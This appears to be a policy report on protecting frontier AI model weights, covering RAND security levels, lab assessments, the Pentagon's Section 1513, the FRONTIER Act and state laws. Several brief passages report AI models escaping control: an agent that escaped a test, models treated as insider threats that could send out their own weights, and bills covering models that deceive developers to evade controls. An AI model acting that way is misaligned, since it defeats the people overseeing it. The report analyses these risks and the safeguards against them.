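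RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 site for running finished models. The design splits the system into isolated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. An intruder who sends a command in through a diode can't get anything back out through it. The design also calls for mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components. According to RAND, companies could build such a site today with proven technology. But its software would be fixed, its connections limited and physical access restricted, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab couldn't serve its ordinary customers this way, and training a new model there would be even harder.

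The Institute for Security and Technology's SL5 Task Force, the main effort to make SL5 practical for commercial labs, has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data center operators and chip companies, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In *Security*, a talk she gave while co-leading the group, Thiergart (2025) said the aim was to give American labs the option of deploying SL5 within three years.

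That aim explains why the standard the group published in May 2026, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, begins with the slowest jobs: constructing facilities, buying hardware and building up the organization's skills. A lab can change its password rules in an afternoon, but it can't easily rebuild a data center it has just finished. Edouard Harris had the same worry about sites such as Stargate. According to MATS, a research training program, Thiergart has since founded a separate organization, also called Security Level 5, which is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs. It hopes to show a technical path to real ones by 2028.

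IST also wants these defenses to protect a lab from its own models, which it regards as possible insider threats. Security and safety overlap here, because controls that stop a thief from stealing the weights can also stop a model from sending them out.

RAND's Sella Nevo thinks the labs can't manage this alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes a national program to develop secure hardware, software and facilities and better ways of vetting staff. He too describes the result as an option, to use if keeping out the most capable states becomes strategically important. But the government would have to decide to use it before a theft, and a theft might be the first clear sign that it was necessary.

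### Where the labs are now

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The assessments don't appear to be public.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the security of both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3," as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic had conceded much of this in its August risk report, writing that its defenses were not good enough against sophisticated insiders or against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques,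 and that no leading developer had reached the level required. A company has little reason to invent a weakness like that, so the admission is better evidence than the anonymous sources. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, since Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' servers.

OpenAI answered that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). It apparently didn't name a level. Anthropic said that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and requires companies and government to cooperate. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wants independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems so they can judge the safeguards. At present the public learns a lab's security level from two unnamed people, so this would be an improvement.

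Two days before the report, the NSA had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials said the danger was not immediate or widespread. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break certain encryption standards. Intelligence agencies would want such software more than almost anything else a lab owns, and SL3 is not designed to keep those agencies out.

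### What better security costs

Labs don't publish detailed security budgets, so the time they give up for security is easier to measure than the money they spend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said no incident prompted the decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists the main changes. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. It is moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude, so that an attacker has fewer suppliers to go through.

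Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that AI tools were finding flaws on this scale throughout the industry.

He considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. By his figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Theft of the weights would eliminate the whole lead, at least for that model. If the lead is nine months and is all that matters, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a theft by about 15 percentage points or more. That is a large reduction to expect from six weeks' work, but the work also serves alignment, much of it will protect later models, and a stolen model can do harm regardless of who is ahead.

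SL4 and SL5 would cost more. Rosen said that they would also slow research for as long as the rules lasted, because companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. A lab that did this alone would fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more."

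### NIST's guidance for AI systems

The 800-53 catalog wasn't written for AI, and it contains little about guarding a two-terabyte file that thousands of chips need to use at once. NIST is working on this in a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An overlay selects and adapts entries from the catalog for one kind of system. The AI overlays will cover different uses of AI and particular components, including training data and model weights. They are supposed to protect a system's integrity and availability as well as its secrets, so they also cover sabotage.

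The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which looks for gaps in the existing standards, lists the poisoning of a model during training and attacks on chips' built-in software alongside the theft of weights. Sabotage deserves this attention because, unlike theft, it may leave a lab with a model that it shouldn't trust.

NIST can't require anyone to follow the overlays. But RAND built its SL3 list from the same catalog, and Congress has told the Pentagon to draw on the same family of NIST documents, so a government official who wanted to make this advice mandatory could build on existing work.

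### How a contract makes a standard binding

The Defense Department can refuse to buy from a private lab that doesn't protect its model weights, though it can't order the lab to protect them. The main law here is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, part of the annual defense authorization act that became law on December 18, 2025. In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro calls it an important first.

Congress required the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires, covering insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft. The department must then change its contracting rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host those systems have to follow the framework. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national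 security systems, the government's name for the networks that handle intelligence, military command and classified information. This is considerably more ambitious than SL3, because Congress wanted protection against attackers that SL3 leaves out.

The Defense Department is supposed to build, where feasible, on its certification program for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, a company that handles sensitive defense information has to show that it meets the security rules before it can win certain contracts. Depending on how sensitive the information is, the company assesses itself, hires an accredited assessor or is assessed by the government. If the company lies about the result, the government can sue it under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses, while a lab that breaks a promise in its own safety framework faces no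 comparable penalty.

CMMC has mostly not applied to the weights of commercial models, but section 1513 would change that. Congress defined the covered technology as any AI system the Defense Department acquires, along with its weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to develop it. If the department buys a lab's best commercial model, the rule could therefore apply to the same weights the lab uses to serve its other customers.

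A lab that sells the Pentagon a subscription could argue that it has provided a service and that the department hasn't acquired a system. Or the lab could put a separate copy of the system in a highly secure building for the military and leave the original where it was. This would protect the military's copy from theft but not the original. The broad definition seems to count against both arguments, but Congress also told the department to tailor its requirements narrowly to what each contractor does, and a lab would cite that instruction. The department will have to settle these points in the contract rule, and the rule will do little for lab security if the department accepts the lab's arguments.

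Congress also worried about requiring too much. The department must weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing the risk, and design the requirements so that officials can compare the tradeoffs openly. This is sensible, but an official reluctant to impose requirements could also use it to justify asking for very little.

### Deadlines, and next year's bill

Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework or changing the contract rules. The framework must include a timetable, so the department can choose its own deadlines. The only fixed deadline was for an update to the congressional defense committees, due within 180 days, or by June 16, 2026. It isn't clear whether the department met that deadline, and neither a finished framework nor a new contract rule seems to have appeared by early December. Until a rule takes effect, section 1513 doesn't require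 labs to do anything.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* wouldn't speed this up. It would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, and a framework for getting new models onto the department's platforms quickly, including their security approval. (The bill's section 1513 is about autonomous weapons and is unrelated to last year's section 1513.) The incident program could be useful to labs if the department shares its findings with them. The deployment framework could work against stricter security rules, because each new requirement adds a check that officials must complete before they can use a model.

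The committee approved the bill 44 to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and disputes over total defense spending and military action against Iran made the outcome uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The existing section 1513 stays in force whatever happens to the new bill. Democrats have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracting when they take over both chambers in January, so they may ask about the status of the framework.

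Even a strict contract rule wouldn't bind a lab that decides Pentagon contracts don't justify rebuilding its data centers. The Pentagon also can't apply the rule to a company it refuses to buy from, and it has designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

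## The FRONTIER Act and state laws on protecting model weights

Congress could set security rules for every frontier developer, including those that don't sell to the Pentagon. It hasn't done so yet, but three states have passed laws that touch on the protection of model weights, and members of Congress have drafted several bills. The most detailed bill is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23.

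The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to LawAI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to join him. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the two split up the draft because it ran to 269 pages and might have had to pass through eight committees. The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act.

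The Hugging Face break-in in July and similar incidents with other developers' models that summer put more pressure on Congress. Two representatives introduced a shutdown bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act asked for new language on containing models (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, more than 100 House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

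### Who would have to comply

The FRONTIER Act would apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold BIS used in the Diffusion Rule. Fine-tuning would count toward the total. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, would be a "frontier developer" and would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.

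The other duties depend on a company's size over the previous 36 months, including its affiliates. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A company has to meet both tests to enter a class. Three invented companies, each with a model above the threshold, show how this works:

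| Company | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | $1.2 billion | Large |
| B | $3 billion | $20 billion | Large, because its revenue is below $5 billion |
| C | $6 billion | $12 billion | Very large |

Company B spends far more on AI than Company C and may well have the better model, but it would avoid the closest scrutiny because its sales are too low. This is a poor way to decide whose weights need the most protection, since a lab's weights can be worth stealing even if it sells little. A lab that had raised $15 billion and sold nothing would not count as large, so it wouldn't need a security plan. The revenue test presumably exists to spare small firms the cost of compliance, but a company that has spent $15 billion can afford to hire an auditor.

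The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise these thresholds but not lower them. As algorithms improve, dangerous models might need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### One clause on security

A large developer would have a year after the bill became law to publish and start following a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes to the incident in certain ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

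The July bill covers risks from how a developer stores a model, which the June draft did not mention. A developer would therefore have to consider what a thief might do with its weights.

The framework has to address nine topics. The one about theft, in section 4(a)(2)(G), is "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer." The clause doesn't mention encryption, staff vetting or any security level, and it doesn't cover training methods or distillation.

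By itself, this clause would require a lab to describe its security and then do what it described. A lab could comply by promising to check its access list once a year and doing so. If it promised to meet SL3 and fell short, it would be breaking the law, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The bill partly guards against this by requiring a developer that significantly changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. This would prevent a lab from quietly weakening a good plan, though the lab could still start with a weak one.

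Section 3(b) could turn the description into a real standard. It would give a new under secretary of commerce for AI security 180 days to issue "minimum requirements" for frameworks, covering all nine topics. The under secretary could require every large developer to commit to RAND's 262 controls. But a rule requiring only that every framework contain a chapter on security and name the executive in charge would arguably also satisfy the text. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote about the June draft, describes a similar power as setting "minimum quality standards." The June draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce leave that power unused, but the July bill requires the under secretary to issue the rules.

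Congress would do better to name a level of attacker that labs must be able to stop and leave the details to the under secretary. As written, the bill would leave the most important decision about lab security to an official whose post doesn't exist yet, and who would have to set up an office, propose rules and consider public comments within six months. RAND's list would help, but the Pentagon has apparently not finished its own framework almost a year after Congress asked for it.

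### Auditors and assessors

Every year, a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would get access to the developer's records, staff and systems, but the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on site and take no notes. This is a sensible precaution because notes on where a developer keeps its weights could help someone steal them.

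A lab that faithfully follows a weak framework would pass this audit. Very large developers would therefore also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months.

The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a strange way to judge security. An IVO could reasonably decide that the same defenses were adequate for one model and inadequate for another that was better at hacking banks. But it would have to estimate the value of both models to do so, and two honest assessors could easily disagree.

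Suppose an IVO tells Company C on March 1 that a test server holds a poorly guarded copy of its weights. The under secretary gets the report the same day. The company has until March 15 to explain what it will do, and the IVO has another week to judge whether that would be enough. By March 31, the company must send the under secretary its response and the IVO's opinion, and publish a version of the report without the details that would help a hacker.

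The company would face penalties for missing these deadlines, but it's less clear whether it would be penalized for leaving the copy where it was. The bill requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it doesn't require companies to always follow an IVO's recommendations.

An IVO would have reason to be strict, because it could lose its license if a company it had approved turned out to be badly protected. It would keep the license if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. But victims of a catastrophe generally couldn't sue an IVO for carelessness, because the bill allows suits only over death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without some protection from lawsuits, but this is a lot of protection for a firm whose job is to catch mistakes.

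### Reporting a theft

Frontier developers of any size would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Such incidents include unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and changing or stealing them, even if nobody has yet used them to do harm. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

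This would be a real improvement for the government, which currently relies on labs to disclose thefts voluntarily. But the reporting rule would not have covered either of the best-known breaches, because neither Linwei Ding nor the hacker who got into OpenAI's forum is known to have reached any weights.

The June draft also counted "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident, which could have included a jailbreak like the one Amazon found in Fable 5. The July bill dropped that phrase and expanded the definition to include harm that results from a catastrophic risk and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A developer would therefore have to report a theft of weights even if it did no damage, but usually wouldn't have to report a harmless jailbreak. This makes sense, since a developer can fix many jailbreaks but can't undo a theft.

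State attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident reports and IVO assessments, and could sue to enforce the rules. Having more enforcers would make it harder for an administration friendly to the labs to ignore violations. Sharing the reports would also put descriptions of the labs' weaknesses in more government offices, and the bill leaves it to the under secretary to set rules for sending them securely.

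Employees might learn of a theft before their managers decide to report it. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but unlike the June draft, it doesn't protect employees from retaliation. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations of the law itself. For example, a lab's failure to encrypt its weights as promised would be a violation but not yet an incident. This omission matters because lab staff who complained to Gladstone about poor security wanted to stay anonymous.

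The penalty for breaking most of these rules is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A lab that promised to encrypt its weights and left them unencrypted for 90 days could owe up to $90 million. That is more than Company A's total revenue of $60 million over three years, but less than 1% of what Company C spent on AI.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for that, the secretary could act first but would have to explain why in writing. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days and be renewable. A company that violated an order could owe $10 million a day, and a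 person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Such an order would be much easier to understand and contest than Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic. The secretary would have to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show the evidence.

But under the bill, a company generally couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary had made it final. The secretary could therefore impose a shutdown like Fable's, which lasted nineteen days, and lift it before a judge could decide whether it was justified. A company could still go to court immediately to argue that the law was unconstitutional.

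According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill explicitly applies the limit to the president. It would also stop a future secretary from using export law to get around the limit, but only if the secretary gave catastrophic risk as the reason. Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence and emerging technology, and an official could cite them again without mentioning a catastrophe. A court would then have to decide whether those were the real reasons.

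The emergency power could occasionally help with security. If hackers were already inside a lab's network, the secretary might forbid the lab to use a dangerous model internally until it had moved the weights to a safer system. An order would do little after a theft, because a thief abroad would have no reason to obey it. An order can also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's answers. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to a Chinese company that distilled the model on its own.

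### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, both take effect on January 1, 2027. All three use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks that covers the security of their model weights.

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compared these laws with the June draft. The table adds the July version of the FRONTIER Act:

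| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it | The same, with federal minimum requirements for the plan |
| Reporting a theft of weights | If it causes harm | If it causes harm | If it causes harm | In every case |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
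| Outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

None of the three states requires a lab to meet a particular security standard. A lab must describe in its framework how it protects its weights, and the state attorney general can sue if the lab doesn't do what it described. These laws go further than the voluntary promises that RAND examined in 2025, but they don't let a state punish a lab merely because a competent thief could steal its model.

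The California law refers to "unreleased" weights. A lab could argue that this excludes the weights of a model it already sells through an app, even though customers never receive them. The federal bill avoids this problem by using "nonpublic" instead.

The rule on reporting thefts is the weakest part of the state laws. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model and nobody was hurt, the lab might not have to tell any of the three states. Spies usually try to avoid being noticed, so the rule excludes the most likely kind of serious theft.

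The state laws and the federal bill also differ in which developers they count as large. The states generally count a frontier developer as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Company A would be too small to meet that test but would count as large under the federal bill. A company with revenue of $600 million a year that had spent only $900 million on AI over three years would be large only under the state laws. If the federal bill overrode those laws, that company would no longer have to publish a plan for protecting its weights.

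### What would happen to the state laws

Overriding state law in this way is called preemption. Obernolte mainly argues that developers shouldn't have to follow a patchwork of different rules, and his office presents the bill as a uniform national standard. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so he and Trahan needed something narrower. Their June draft would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. In a letter that month, 203 lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use even this narrower ban to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

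The July bill restricted states on fewer subjects but removed the time limit. Under section 9(b), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: public disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what the three state laws require, and according to Saxena, Trahan's office said those laws would be federalized. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would override existing state laws, since California could argue that its law came before the federal one.

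A state law that only required labs to encrypt their weights or meet SL3 doesn't obviously fall into any of the three areas, because it would regulate what a lab does rather than what it discloses, whom it hires as an auditor or what it reports. If courts read section 9(b) literally, the bill would stop a state from requiring a lab to describe its security but not from telling the lab how to secure its weights. A lab would surely argue that the state law conflicted with the federal system, and it might win. The June draft would have more clearly blocked a state law of this kind that applied to models in development.

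Section 9 has no delayed start, but labs would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the under secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for incident reports. States might therefore be unable to enforce their own rules before the federal ones start. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked Congress not to override state laws until their replacements were ready.

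For the security of weights alone, the July bill's benefits would probably outweigh its drawbacks once its rules took effect. Labs would have to report thefts that looked harmless, hire auditors in every state, and follow plans that met a federal minimum. States would lose the power to demand more in those areas. That loss would matter most if the under secretary set weak requirements.

Trahan has since moved toward the states' position. On November 19 she published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption," under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but more protective ones would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A 72-hour federal deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one, while a state could still demand reports within a day. Courts might have trouble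 deciding which penalties are more protective, because Illinois's penalty for a repeat violation is higher than the July bill's penalty for a one-day violation but lower than its penalty for a week-long one.

The administration has meanwhile tried to limit state laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. A Republican had written the bill and a state House committee had passed it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state laws without Congress. No executive order has repealed the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

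### Rival bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was the first bill to follow the Hugging Face break-in. Sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, it would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

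The bill would do nothing about a stolen model, because the developer can't switch it off. It covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agent used an unreleased model and escaped from a test. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends.

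In the first week of December, members of Congress published two tougher proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Of these bills, it comes closest to the licensing agency that Gladstone proposed in 2024. A licensing agency could make good security a condition of approval, which would give a lab a much stronger reason to protect its weights than a fine would. But if a lab needs approval only to release a model, the weights could still be poorly guarded for months before the lab applies.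 The Senate has not passed the bill.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They first published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The evaluators might notice an unguarded server sooner than an auditor who visits once a year. But more people would have access to the models, so the government would need to vet the evaluators carefully.

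SAFE would require models to meet government safety standards and would let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gained new abilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Most of this wouldn't start for 18 months, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three bills and the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

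Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill that provides for public safety plans, outside evaluators and incident reports. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

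Labs might learn more about actual break-ins from a smaller proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, by Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican. It would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* explains that the board couldn't impose rules and that nobody would face liability because of its findings. A company is more likely to explain honestly how someone got in if the answer won't lead to a fine. If somebody reported a theft of weights, the board could tell other labs what to fix. House Republicans introduced the bill in November, and it has not become law.

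### Where things stand in December

The original FRONTIER Act has not become law either. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in July, and it had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors by September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, possibly in a package with the 11 bills that the Science Committee had approved. He has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though she says they are still talking. All of these bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

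According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and a new AI safety caucus in the House already has more than two dozen members from both parties. These majorities are too small to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so the sponsors will need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. They may offer preemption in return, since the administration and the companies have wanted it more than any other part of the original bill.

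## Arguments for and against mandatory federal security standards

A lab has good reason to guard its models even if no law requires it, because the weights are its main product. Mitch and colleagues cite this as an argument against government intervention, and add that many frontier developers have plenty of money and expertise. Supporters of a mandate answer that a lab has a financial reason to prevent only its own losses, while most of the damage from a theft could fall on others.

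### Who bears the loss

Suppose a lab is considering a $500 million security program that would make the theft of its best model two percentage points less likely. A theft would cost the lab $10 billion in lost business. It would cost the rest of the country another $50 billion, for example because the thief used the model to break into banks and hospitals.

The program cuts the chance of theft by two percentage points, so the lab's expected gain is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. The expected gain to everyone, including the lab, is 2% of $60 billion, or $1.2 billion. The program is worth $700 million more than its $500 million cost, but buying it would leave the lab $300 million worse off, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will turn it down. The lab would pay for the program only if it cut the chance of theft by at least five percentage points, while the country would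 benefit from any cut above about 0.8 points.

Congress regulated chemical plants for a similar reason. A plant's owner would bear only part of the harm if someone stole or blew up its chemicals, and more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site.

Nobody can measure most of these inputs well. The lab can estimate what the program costs, but its own loss from a theft is harder, because an intelligence agency that steals a model may never compete with the lab for customers. The two percentage points would be mostly guesswork, since there is no public record of thefts of frontier weights. The loss to the rest of the country is the least certain, because it depends on who has the model and what they do with it.

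Fairly small changes to these guesses can reverse the answer. If the program cuts the chance of theft by only half a percentage point, the total gain is $300 million, which is less than the program costs. The same is true if the rest of the country would lose $10 billion rather than $50 billion. The argument is a good reason to expect labs to spend too little on security, but Congress can't use it to work out how much they should spend.

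A mandate also isn't the government's only option. A subsidy of a little over $300 million would persuade the lab too, though taxpayers would then be paying for a rich company's security. Congress could instead make labs liable for the damage done with stolen models, but that would work badly if victims never found out that the hacker had used one.

### Competition and secret intelligence

A lab that spends six weeks on security gives its rivals that much time to catch up. RAND warns that labs may invest less in security if they think their competitors are doing the same. A common standard removes much of this disadvantage, at least among American labs. Amodei made this argument for AI rules in general in his November essay: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story).

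Another reason to cover every lab is that a spy who wants a frontier model needs to steal only one. If four labs have models of similar ability and three guard theirs well, the spy can target the fourth, and the country gains little from the other three labs' spending on security. RAND describes a similar weak-link problem in the electric grid and in payment cards, where one careless company can endanger the rest.

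An American standard wouldn't bind Chinese labs, so a strict one could help them catch up. Gladstone replies that preventing theft protects the American lead. This argument is stronger for security rules than for most other regulation, but the objection would still be serious if a standard slowed research a lot and stopped few thefts.

Supporters also point out that the government knows things the labs don't. RAND gives the example of an intelligence agency that discovers a campaign of fraudulent emails aimed at AI labs. The agency writes a "tearline," a version of its report that leaves out the secret sources. Another agency passes this to the labs, which search their systems for signs of the campaign and report back even if they find nothing. The government then combines their reports and gives more details to the labs that found something.

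Government testers can also imitate the methods of particular foreign intelligence services and run longer tests. CISA once spent eight months testing a federal agency, whereas RAND found that commercial tests typically last two to three months.

The government could offer all this help without a mandate. Its intelligence supports the case for a mandate mainly because officials who know what foreign intelligence services can do can better decide which attackers a standard should guard against. They would also have to share what they know. One industry expert told RAND that the government sends companies too much technical data they could get elsewhere and too little analysis to help executives make decisions.

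### Who wants a mandate

The largest developers now ask for binding rules, but mostly about safety rather than security. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the framework OpenAI proposed in June, which would require government testing before release and a yearly outside audit but would not let the testers block a release. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block one. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios in December that "there is no path forward without regulation."

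Safety groups want the government to write the rules itself. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They focused on models that escape human control and did not specifically ask for protection against theft.

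The White House has promoted voluntary measures. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* lists the ban on mandatory licensing first among the notable features of Trump's June executive order. But a security standard differs from a license, because the government could require a lab to encrypt its weights and still let it release any model it liked. Trump has also signed a defense act that requires the Pentagon to impose security standards through contracts, so he evidently accepts some mandatory standards when the government is the customer.

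David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture," meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The R Street Institute and the James Madison Institute, both free-market groups, also oppose coercive control over model releases. However, *A Playbook for AI Policy*, from the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls for the government to ensure that the top labs are secure against foreign infiltration and espionage. This position is compatible with opposing government control over what models do.

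Wiblin, a safety advocate, suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could require labs to prevent the theft of their model weights before training more powerful models. He counts this among several popular measures, some of which he thinks could win 70 or more votes in the Senate, enough to override a veto there. He also thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights, although no confirmed case is public.

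### Outdated rules and paper compliance

Written rules can become outdated as technology changes. Federal auditors found in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants no longer found it relevant. Rules for AI security could become outdated sooner, because AI security changes much faster than chemical plants do.

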